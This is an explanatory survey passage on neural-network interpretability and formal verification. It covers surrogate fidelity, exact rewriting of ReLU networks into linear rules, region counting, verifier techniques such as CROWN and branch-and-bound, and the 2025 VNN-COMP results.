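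An imperfect explanation can still reveal some defects. In the previous section's example, Bastani and colleagues' small trees showed that a model was using a feature that gave away the outcome. If a surrogate suggests that the network refuses young applicants with high incomes, an inspector can run the network on such applicants. One clear case confirms the defect, and a false lead wastes only a few runs. For this purpose, the surrogate doesn't have to be faithful, as long as it suggests useful things to test and someone tests them on the network.

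The reply fails when an inspector finds no defect in the surrogate and concludes that the network has none. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internals, points out that a simplified stand-in may omit some of the network's mechanisms or introduce others. Even a more accurate explanation can miss a defect if it describes only selected features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that a faithful replacement for part of a network may have too narrow a set of features to represent an unsafe one, which then goes unobserved.

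A clean surrogate is still some evidence, and for defects that show up in a single decision it is possible to calculate how much. If the network makes an unacceptable decision on some input, then either the surrogate makes an unacceptable decision there too or the two disagree. Therefore

Pr[network's decision is unacceptable] ≤ Pr[surrogate's decision is unacceptable] + Pr[they disagree]

If an inspector has established that the surrogate never makes an unacceptable decision, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 99.9% of the million applications, then the network makes at most 1,000 unacceptable decisions among them. A similar bound may be good enough for a film recommender, where an occasional bad decision does little harm.

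For the bank, all 1,000 could still fall on the same 2,000 people. The limit also does not protect against an attacker who can choose the inputs, because the attacker needs only one that works. Some defects, such as a difference in approval rates between groups, do not show up in any single decision.

Balagopalan and colleagues observe that any explanation without perfect fidelity is wrong about some inputs, which some researchers take as a reason to build readable models instead. But an explanation with a small error can still prove that a defect is absent if the error is bounded on every input in the domain. Suppose a network's output must never exceed 0.9. If the explanation's output never exceeds 0.85 and is always within 0.04 of the network's, then the network's output never exceeds 0.89. An average error of 0.04 would not support this conclusion, because the error on a single input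 could be much larger.

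## Can a network be rewritten exactly in a readable form?

Every ReLU network has an explanation with no error. The network computes one linear formula in each linear region of its input space, so it is equivalent to a list of linear formulas, each with a condition for when it applies.

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that the conditions are linear too. Once we fix which units are on (giving a positive output) and which are off (giving zero), the weighted sum entering each unit is a linear function of the input, so "this unit is on" becomes an inequality such as 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 > 0. A pattern for N units is a set of N such inequalities, and the inputs that satisfy all of them form a single flat-sided region without holes or dents.

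The small network from the first section can be rewritten as two rules: y = x₁ − x₂ when x₁ ≥ x₂, and y = x₂ − x₁ otherwise. The rules are shorter and easier to read than the network, and they give the same output for every pair of real numbers.

### Turning every unit into a branch

Schlüter and colleagues produce such rules automatically in the form of Typed Affine Decision Structures (TADS). A TADS resembles a decision tree, but its leaves hold linear formulas and its branches can rejoin. The method uses symbolic execution, a technique from software analysis that runs a program on symbols in place of numbers. On the small network it works like this:

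1. Start with the symbols x₁ and x₂. The first layer turns them into x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁.
2. Replace the first unit with a branch on "x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0". If the condition holds, keep x₁ − x₂, and otherwise put zero in its place.
3. Do the same for the second unit inside both branches, which gives four paths.
4. Remove any path that no input can follow. Both units are off only if x₁ < x₂ and x₂ < x₁, which is impossible.
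5. Merge parts that always give the same output. Both conditions hold only when x₁ = x₂, where the output is zero. The formula x₁ − x₂ also gives zero there, so this path can join the one for x₁ > x₂.

In larger networks, a solver checks whether any input satisfies all the inequalities along a path. No step changes the function, so the result is exactly equal to the original network.

Exactness also allows arithmetic on whole networks. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on XOR with the same architecture but different training settings, then subtracted one TADS from the other. The outputs differed by more than 0.3 in only eight regions, all near the centre of the square. The two networks classified inputs in the centre the same way and disagreed mainly along the boundaries between the classes. The subtraction proves that no other region has a difference above 0.3, which random sampling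 might have suggested but could not have proved.

The time for such a comparison grows with the square of the number of regions, so the method is practical only if there are not too many.

### How many regions there can be

With N units, there are 2ᴺ on/off patterns. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

When a network has few inputs, most of these patterns cannot occur. Take one hidden layer and two inputs, so that each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A new line crosses k existing lines in at most k points, which cut it into at most k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Adding up the splits for N lines gives at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For d inputs the general bound, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N, is

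C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

For one hidden layer of 300 units, this gives:

| Inputs | Maximum number of regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | about 8 × 10³⁰ |
| 300 or more | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

A loan form with 20 fields already allows far more regions than any computer could list, and a photograph has so many pixels that there is no reduction at all.

More layers raise the limit because each layer can divide every region that the previous layers created. If the 300 units form two layers of 150, a network with two inputs can have up to 11,326 × 11,326 regions, or about 128 million.

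A smaller domain lowers the number of patterns that occur. The three-unit network from the first section, which computes y = 2g₁ − g₂ + g₃, has eight possible patterns. Six of them occur somewhere in the plane, each with a different formula, but only two occur in the unit square. Restricting the domain is therefore one of the few ways to make an exact rewriting smaller without making it less accurate.

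### What the digit-recognition study had to restrict

In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) applied TADS to 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network had five layers of ten units. They state that a full explanation of even a medium-sized network is far from feasible, so they reduced the number of inputs and the domain.

They reduced the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of images varies most. They then trained the network on each image's position along the first two or six of these directions instead of on its pixels. The network classified 46% of test images correctly with two inputs and 74% with six. The same architecture reached 91% with all 784 pixels.

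They then built the TADS only for a small neighbourhood of a single image. The two-dimensional version, for an image of a 9, had 51 nodes. The six-dimensional version, for an image of a 1, had roughly 4,600, though the change of image may account for some of the growth. About a tenth of the original number of dimensions was enough to bring accuracy back to 90%, but that is still about thirteen times as many as in the six-dimensional version.

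The TADS for the 9 is complete within its neighbourhood, so it contains every region where the network gives a wrong answer. One of these regions includes an image that looks almost identical to the original, but the network classifies it as a 5.

A proof about the compressed numbers can also cover the original pixels. Nolte and colleagues calculate that changing every pixel by at most ε moves each compressed number by at most about 20ε. So if the network's answer stays the same whenever each compressed number changes by up to 0.3, it also stays the same whenever each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by up to 0.015. This works because the compression is part of the network they analyse, so the proof doesn't apply to a network trained on full images.

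*Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which scan images with small filters, and uses the resulting trees to analyse fairness and robustness. The thesis also draws a network's decision boundaries on two-dimensional slices of the input space. Such a drawing can be exact on its slice, but it will not show defects elsewhere.

### Counting the regions of trained networks

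Trained networks may have far fewer regions than the maximum. Chu and colleagues offer some evidence for this from OpenBox, their method for extracting the linear formulas. OpenBox runs the network on each training input, records which units are on, and, if the pattern is new, computes the corresponding formula and inequalities. This takes little more computation than running the network on the training data and multiplying its weight matrices together once for each new pattern.

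OpenBox was applied to three small ReLU networks, and to three more with the same layout that were trained to have sparse and non-negative weights.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Possible patterns | Found in the ordinary network | Found in the sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 2 | 22 | 4,194,304 | 266 | 41 |
| Ankle boots or bags | 784 | 10 | 1,024 | 78 | 3 |
| Coats or pullovers | 784 | 10 | 1,024 | 23 | 18 |

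The sparse network for boots and bags classified 99.9% of test images correctly, and all its training images fell into only three patterns. Training a network to be easy to rewrite can therefore reduce the number of rules considerably.

For the points in a plane, much of the reduction comes from having only two inputs. The hidden layers have 4, 16 and 2 units, so by the line-counting argument, there are at most 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028 regions. OpenBox found 266, about 4% of that.

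The low counts for the images of clothes are weaker evidence, because OpenBox records only patterns that training images produce. The first hidden layer has eight units. Unless their weights are linearly dependent, their eight weighted sums of the 784 pixel values can take any combination, so all 256 on/off patterns of that layer occur somewhere in the input space, though some may need pixel values outside the permitted range. The counts of 78 and 23 mainly reflect where the 8,000 images fall, and the networks may well have more formulas than that.

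As Chu and colleagues ran it, OpenBox gives exact formulas for the regions it finds, but does not faithfully explain the network over its whole domain. They suggest adding a formula whenever a new input falls in an unlisted region, though the list will still omit any defect in a region that no input has reached.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows more generally that the average number of activation patterns in a randomly initialised network is at most roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, however many layers the network has. In the paper's experiments, the bound also held during training. For 22 units and two inputs, it gives 484, fairly close to the 266 that OpenBox found. With 784 inputs, the bound is too large to be useful.

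A program has to search the domain systematically to obtain a complete list of regions. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for any bounded domain with flat sides, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. It starts from one input and finds the first-layer region around it. It then checks which sides of that region it can cross, moves to the neighbours, and continues until it has visited every first-layer region. It searches inside each of these in the same way for the second layer, and so on. The checks are linear programs, which are problems of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Computers solve them quickly.

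AffineLens also handles convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers. Wei and colleagues point out that sampling can miss small regions near a decision boundary that an exhaustive search would find.

| Method | What it covers | How its cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| TADS | All inputs, or a chosen region | With the number of paths |
| OpenBox | Regions that contain training inputs | With the number of training inputs |
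| AffineLens | All regions in a bounded domain | With the number of regions |

AffineLens has to visit every region, so its running time grows with the number of regions. If a network with 300 units and 20 inputs came close to its maximum of 8 × 10³⁰ regions, listing them at a million per second would take more than 10¹⁷ years.

### Do millions of exact rules explain anything?

Even for a tiny network, the rules can be longer than the network. Each network for clothes has 6,304 weights and constants. A single rule needs up to ten inequalities and a formula for the difference between the two class scores, each with 784 coefficients and a constant, which makes up to 8,635 numbers. There are 78 such rules for the boots and bags. Chu and colleagues shorten them by removing inequalities that the others already imply, and the first-layer inequalities repeat across rules, but the full list is still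 much longer than the network.

A long rule can still be readable. Chu and colleagues display the 784 coefficients of a formula as a picture, and for boots the picture highlights the ankle and the heel. The number of rules is the bigger problem. An inspector who spent one minute on each of a million rules would need about eight working years. Even then, some defects would be hard to notice, because unfair treatment of one group may result from small differences spread over thousands of rules.

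Many neighbouring rules may differ only slightly. Schlüter and colleagues expect much of the detail to be noise from training, and suggest simplifying a TADS while keeping the change in output within a tolerance. The simplified TADS would have a bounded error on every input, which is enough to prove that some defects are absent. However, as they acknowledge, the full TADS has to be built first, so this does not yet help with networks whose TADS is too large to build. They hope to get around this by building the TADS up in parts.

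Another option is to let a program read the rules. To find out whether the output ever exceeds 0.9, it can solve one linear program per region, which is feasible even for a million regions. The inspector then reads only the answer. But formal verification programs can answer the same question without first writing out every region, for example by branch-and-bound, which rules out many patterns at once. Schlüter and colleagues accept that such programs currently scale better than TADS, but claim that TADS can describe all the inputs that violate a requirement, where a verifier typically returns one.

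A program can search an exact list of millions of rules, and a person can look up the rule for any input. But a global explanation is meant to let a person understand the whole network by reading it, and a list that long does not.

### Binarized networks as decision diagrams

Merging can save much more when a network computes with bits. In a binarized network, every input is 0 or 1, and every unit compares a weighted sum with a threshold and outputs one of two values. Such a network is a logical function, so a decision diagram can represent it exactly. The diagram checks the inputs one by one in a fixed order. It resembles a decision tree, but its paths merge as soon as the rest of the calculation is the same.

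For a unit that is on when at least three of its five inputs are on, a full tree needs 31 checks. But the unit's output depends only on how many inputs are on, so the paths for "first on, second off" and "first off, second on" can merge. With all such merges, nine checks are enough. For a majority of 101 inputs, the merged diagram has 2,601 checks, while the full tree has about 2.5 × 10³⁰.

Shi, Shih, Darwiche and Choi (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile whole networks by building a diagram for each unit and combining them. For a unit with integer weights, the diagram only has to track the running total. If the absolute values of the weights add to W, there are at most W + 1 possible totals after each input, so n inputs need at most n(W + 1) checks. With arbitrary decimal weights, nearly all the totals may be different, in which case few paths merge.

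Combining units can bring the exponential growth back, because the diagram may have to track several totals at once. Ten units with 100 possible totals each could produce 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations. The order in which the diagram checks the inputs can also greatly affect its size. The method therefore works best for networks with binary inputs, small integer weights and few units, or with a structure that lets many paths merge.

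Once the diagram exists, a program can count the inputs the network classifies as positive, in time proportional to the diagram's size. It can also check whether two networks are equivalent by comparing their fully merged diagrams, which are identical for equivalent networks if both use the same input order. Schlüter and colleagues note that TADS have no such standard form, because their conditions are inequalities over continuous inputs and depend on one another.

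A compact diagram can still be a poor explanation for a person. The diagram with 2,601 checks just tests whether at least 51 of the 101 inputs are on, but someone reading the checks would not easily discover that.

### Transformers as weighted automata

The linear formulas do not apply to ordinary transformers. A transformer's attention layers use exponentials to compute the weight of each earlier token (a word or part of a word), so fixing which units are on does not make the network linear.

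*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different readable form, the weighted automaton. A weighted automaton reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, one for each of a fixed set of states. At each token, it multiplies the list by that token's matrix. After the last token, it combines the list into a single number, such as the probability of the text. For example, an automaton with one state might multiply its number by 0.3 for the letter *a*, by 0.5 for *b*, and by 0.2 at the end of the text. It would then give "ab" a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03.

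Agarwal and colleagues begin with a transformer with a single attention layer. They show that a recurrent calculation can reproduce this layer exactly by processing the tokens in order and keeping a running total of the attention weights and a running weighted average. The weights depend on the last token, so the calculation must be given that token before it starts.

The next step, converting this calculation into an automaton, is only approximate. A program builds a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and fills each cell with the transformer's output for the combined text. For the one-state automaton above, all the rows would be multiples of one another. In general, the number of independent rows (the table's rank) equals the smallest number of states an automaton needs to reproduce the function exactly. If combinations of a few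 rows come close to reproducing the whole table, an automaton with few states can approximate the transformer.

The complete table is infinite, so Agarwal and colleagues limit the length of the beginnings and endings. With two letters and a limit of five, the table has 63 rows, 63 columns and 3,969 entries. With 50,000 tokens, roughly the vocabulary size of a language model, and a limit of only two, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. The method therefore needs a very small vocabulary and short texts. It also needs a table of low rank and a much simpler transformer than those in use.

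Having few states would not guarantee readability either. With 100 states and 50,000 tokens, the matrices would contain 500 million numbers, and the states might not correspond to anything a person could name.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test that uses only samples of a model's output, so it could apply to models whose internals are secret. It checks whether the model's distribution over texts is within a distance ε of an automaton's, where the distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all texts. A model could pass even if the automaton never produces some texts that make up as much as ε/2 of the model's output. If ε is 0.01, that is one text in 200, and all of them could be texts that the model's users would find unacceptable.

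## What can formal verification of neural networks prove today, and at what cost?

Formal verification answers one question about a network without first listing all its linear regions. Someone writes a specification, which is a precise statement of the outputs that the network may give for a set of inputs. A program called a verifier then tries either to prove that the network meets the specification or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a requirement ψ on the output, the verifier has to decide whether

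ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X

For the small network from the first section, with the unit square as X, the specification "y never exceeds 1.5" is true, since y is at most 1. The specification "y never exceeds 0.9" is false, and the input (1, 0) is a counterexample because the network returns 1 there.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false specification, and complete if it always determines whether the specification holds, given enough time. A program is not sound if it tries a million random inputs and reports a proof when none of them violates the specification.

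The most studied specification is local robustness, which requires a classifier to assign the same class to every input within a distance ε of a chosen input.

### Why some networks are hard to verify

The main hardness result is that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved this in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026).

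The proof turns 3-SAT, an NP-complete logic problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If every 3-SAT problem can become a verification problem of similar size, then a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

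Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test networks that encode 3-SAT in this way. For v variables and c clauses, each network has one hidden layer of c + 2v units. One way to build such a network is:

1. Give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. For each clause, add a unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "a or b or not c", this unit is ReLU(c − a − b).
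3. Let the first output be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. For each variable, add two units that together compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let the second output be the sum of these values.

The specification is "no input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0". Any counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a proof of the specification shows that the problem has no solution. Without step 4 the construction would fail, because setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy any list of clauses.

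Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the specification holds is coNP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no complete verifier can run in polynomial time on every ReLU network.

Individual problems can still be easy. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers settled every problem in a set of 100 of these encoded problems with up to 100 variables. Another verifier, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs. One input is enough for a counterexample, while a proof has to rule out every input in the set.

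### Computing bounds on the output

Most verifiers start by computing a range that must contain the output. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. To find the highest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. On the small network it works like this:

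1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2.

The true range of y is 0 to 1. The computed range is correct but loose, because y could reach 2 only if both hidden units returned 1 for the same input, which never happens. The computed range is enough to prove that y never exceeds 2.5, but not that it never exceeds 1.5.

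A method called CROWN bounds each unit by straight lines, which keeps track of how different units depend on the same inputs. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. In the small network l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Hence h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When these are added, the inputs cancel and y is at most 1, which is exact.

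The choice of slope matters for the three-unit network from the first section, y = 2g₁ − g₂ + g₃, which gives the same outputs on the unit square. On the square, g₂ = x₁ and g₃ = x₂, so the lower bound on y becomes (2λ − 1)(x₁ − x₂). This bound can fall to −1 when λ is 0 or 1, but it is always zero when λ is 1/2. An extension called α-CROWN searches for the best slope for each unit.

| Method | Range for the two-unit network | Range for the three-unit network |
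|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| Straight lines with slope 0 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Straight lines with the best slope | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how a network computes its outputs as well as on what those outputs are. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of problems in which a program has rewritten existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. The best verifier settled 171 of the 220 problems.

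These bounds are sound and take polynomial time to compute, but they are not complete. If the range is too wide to prove the specification, the answer is "unknown".

### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the small network, interval bounds become exact after one split on the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ lies between 0 and 1 and h₂ is zero, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other case gives the same range with the units swapped. The two cases cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 1.

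Branch-and-bound repeats this step as often as necessary:

1. Compute bounds for the whole set of inputs, and stop if they prove the specification.
2. Otherwise, choose a unit that could be either on or off, and create one subproblem for each possibility.
3. Compute bounds for each subproblem, and discard those where the bounds prove the specification.
4. Split the remaining subproblems again, and stop when none are left or when a counterexample turns up.

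For a ReLU network, this always ends with an answer, because once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and a linear program can solve each remaining case. But splitting on another unit can double the number of subproblems, so twenty undecided units can produce about a million, and fifty about 10¹⁵. The method is practical only when the bounds settle most cases early, which avoids all the subproblems that further splitting would have created.

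The ACAS Xu networks show how much time early discarding can save. They advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden units, too many for a verifier to try every on/off pattern. Ten specifications for these networks give 186 verification problems across 45 networks. The earliest attempts took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the specification held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

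Much of the improvement comes from handling subproblems more efficiently. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe an extension of CROWN that builds the conditions "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" directly into the bounds. This removes the need for a linear program for each subproblem and lets a graphics processor (GPU) bound thousands of subproblems at once. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, records combinations of on and off units that cannot occur and skips any later subproblem that contains one.

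Verifiers can also split the input ranges. Halving both ranges of the small network gives four smaller squares, and interval bounds put y between 0 and 1 in each. Splitting suits networks with few inputs, because halving every range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs but about 10⁹²⁵ for a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values.

### Results of the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The results below are from 2025. The organisers planned to present the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

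Each problem in the competition consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits within one set of problems could total at most six hours. All verifiers ran on rented machines of equal cost, with at most one GPU. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and no answer scored zero. Seven verifiers took part to the end.

The main track had 16 sets of problems, so each verifier used at most 96 hours of computing time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 problems, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. All 124 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved involved image classifiers.

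The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets. The vision transformers and VGGNet-16 were in a second track for problems that fewer teams had voted to include.

| Problems | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Posed | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
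| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 129 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 175 |
| VGGNet-16 images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 18 |

The overall success rate of 95% depends on the mix of problems. The sentence classifiers are tiny but account for 40% of the main track, and without them the rate is 92%. On the other hand, the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets exclude problems that plain CROWN could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

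### Wrong answers and rounding errors

The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers give different results, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025 they found for the first time that the same input could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the machines rounded intermediate results differently.

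They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples. In the main track, 62 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample under the strict rule, and 495 under the tolerant rule. The winner had none under either rule.

Most of the wrong answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". For the sentence classifiers, the organisers accepted 795 of its proofs under the strict rule but only 413 under the tolerant one. Nearly half of the specifications it reported as proved were therefore false, or at least failed by a margin within the tolerance.

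Verifiers with stronger methods also made mistakes. In one set of 50 problems, every specification has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is false. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA, another verifier, claimed 18. Both received points for these false proofs under the strict rule. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the set.

A proof may not hold if the verifier has a bug, or if it assumes exact arithmetic while the network runs with rounding. Some verifiers, including PyRAT, account for rounding. Kaulen and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

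### Why parameter counts are misleading

VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters, is limited evidence that verification already works for large networks, because each of its 18 specifications covers only small changes to one photograph. Some allow a single pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change slightly.

Verification is easier on a small set of inputs because most units stay either on or off across the whole set. In the small network, suppose x₁ stays within 0.05 of 0.9 and x₂ within 0.05 of 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so h₁ is always on and h₂ is always off. The network is linear on this set, and even interval bounds are exact. A network with millions of units can also be nearly linear on inputs close to a single photograph.

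The input sets can be extremely small. In one group of problems, the task is to check whether a network that recognises objects in a room gives the same answer when the camera moves. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters, and some of the movements are only a hundredth of a millimetre.

Such proofs cover very little of the domain. For the vision transformers, each proof allows every pixel value to change by up to 1/255 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the proof covers at most (2/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸, of all possible images. That number exaggerates the problem, because most possible images are meaningless noise. But the proof almost certainly doesn't apply to a new photograph of the same dog, because some pixel will differ by more than 1/255.

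Verifying a specification over the whole domain is feasible when the network has few inputs. The competition's controller problems use networks with two to six inputs, which describe the state of a system, such as its position and speed. One network labels states as safe. For every state within given limits, the verifier has to check that a labelled state satisfies the safety constraint and that the system never moves from a labelled state to an unlabelled one. The winner settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

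A network with many parameters can be manageable to verify if it has only two inputs. Another set of problems uses specially structured two-input networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. Each problem is to determine whether the output stays within a limit over an entire square of inputs. The winner settled all 32 problems. The number of inputs and the range over which they vary are therefore more informative about difficulty than the parameter count alone.

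### Specifications that cover all inputs

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) point out that most verification research gives no guarantee for inputs far from known examples. They study specifications that cover the whole input domain.

Many of these specifications compare two inputs. A bank might require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score when everything else stays the same. No single applicant can show that a network breaks this rule, which is an example of monotonicity. A counterexample has to be a pair of applicants who differ only in income, where the richer one gets the lower score. (The printed definition in the paper omits the condition that everything else be equal. Without it, two applicants with the same income would always need the same score.)

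Boetius and Leue show how an ordinary verifier can handle such pairs:

1. A small network generates the two inputs to compare. For the bank, it produces two applicants with different incomes and otherwise identical forms.
2. Two copies of the original network process the two inputs.
3. Another small network combines the results into one number, which is negative exactly when the pair breaks the rule. Here it subtracts the poorer applicant's score from the richer one's.

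The verifier then only has to prove that the combined network never returns a negative number. For a form with 20 fields, the combined network has 21 inputs: two incomes and 19 shared fields. It has twice as many hidden units as the original, so the number of on/off patterns is squared.

The small network from the first section is not monotonic, because raising x₁ from 0 to 0.5 while x₂ stays at 0.5 lowers the output from 0.5 to zero. But it satisfies another of the paper's global specifications, Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the output can change. Anywhere on the square, if neither input changes by more than δ, the output changes by at most 2δ.

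Local robustness does not extend easily to the whole domain. If every input had to receive the same class as all its near neighbours, the network would have to give every input the same class, because a chain of small steps could connect any two inputs. Boetius and Leue describe two ways to avoid this. One limits how much the network's scores can change but allows the class to change. The other adds a class that means "not robust here", which the network can use near the boundaries between classes.

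They also formalise a fairness rule, under which changing only a sensitive attribute such as sex must never change the predicted class. A network can satisfy this rule by not receiving the attribute as an input, but they warn that this is not enough for fairness in practice. The network may still use a stand-in for the attribute, such as credit history for age. A proof that the network satisfies the rule would still be correct, because the rule does not cover stand-ins.

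### Using more GPUs

Verifying a network can take much more memory than running it, because the verifier also has to store straight-line bounds. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, standard verifiers need the network and its bounds to fit on one GPU. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 units, the weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes.

They tested two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs. The first splits both the weights and the bounds. On a network with that layer, it reduced peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But in deeper networks, this method has to use interval bounds for some units. The final bounds differed from the single-GPU result by between 2.5 and 5.6 with four layers of 256 units, and by about 750 to 790 with six layers. The bounds were still correct, but a range that wide is unlikely to prove anything useful.

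The second method divides only the weights and reassembles each layer just before using it. Its bounds were identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof for one of the larger CIFAR-100 networks from the competition. During branch-and-bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each unit took up most of the memory, so dividing the weights helped less.

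Adding GPUs lets larger networks fit in memory but does little to offset the growth in subproblems. If each further split doubles the work, 1,024 GPUs allow only ten more splits than one GPU in the same time.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks of similar size, because their attention layers stay non-linear no matter how the verifier splits the units. Verifiers can still bound the attention calculations with straight lines above and below, but these bounds are harder to keep tight.

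The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. They use an architecture simplified to make verification easier. The winning verifier still settled only 125 of the 200 problems within the limit of 100 seconds per problem. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these networks.

In the sentence-classification problems, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units sorts these lists into two classes. The verifier examines only the small network. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. For each sentence, variants with the same meaning were generated, and the verifier has to prove that the small network gives the right class everywhere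 in the smallest box that contains the lists for all of them.

The winner completed this proof for 433 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 647. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret as claims about sentences. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers only the box, and the language model may map another variant of the same sentence to a point outside it.

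Verifying a whole language model would also require a suitable set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A specification would also have to define which answers are acceptable, and nobody has formally defined "harmful medical advice".

### One question at a time

Specifications are hard to write for images as well as for language. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) asks what it would mean for an image classifier to be correct. Presumably it should recognise a dog as a dog, but a verifier would need a mathematical definition of the pictures that show dogs. Anyone who could write that definition would probably not need a neural network. Specifications therefore tend to cover properties that are easier to define, such as robustness or monotonicity.

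A verifier therefore finds only the defects that somebody thought to describe. The ACAS Xu networks have ten specifications, and a network could satisfy all that apply to it while giving dangerous advice in a situation that none of them covers. Similarly, a regulator might use a verifier to prove that an applicant's age never changes the decision of a bank's network. If the network also refuses everyone who recently moved to the country, the proof about age will not reveal it. A faithful global explanation would include that rule, so the regulator could notice it without having suspected it.

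A global explanation must correctly answer questions nobody has asked yet, so it is harder to produce than a proof of a single property. To prove that y never exceeds 1.5 in the small network, a verifier needs only the bound y ≤ 1. That bound doesn't settle whether the network ever gives a positive when both inputs are above 0.5, so the verifier would have to start again to answer that question. The exact rewriting shows that it never does, because two numbers between 0.5 and 1 can't differ by more than 0.5.

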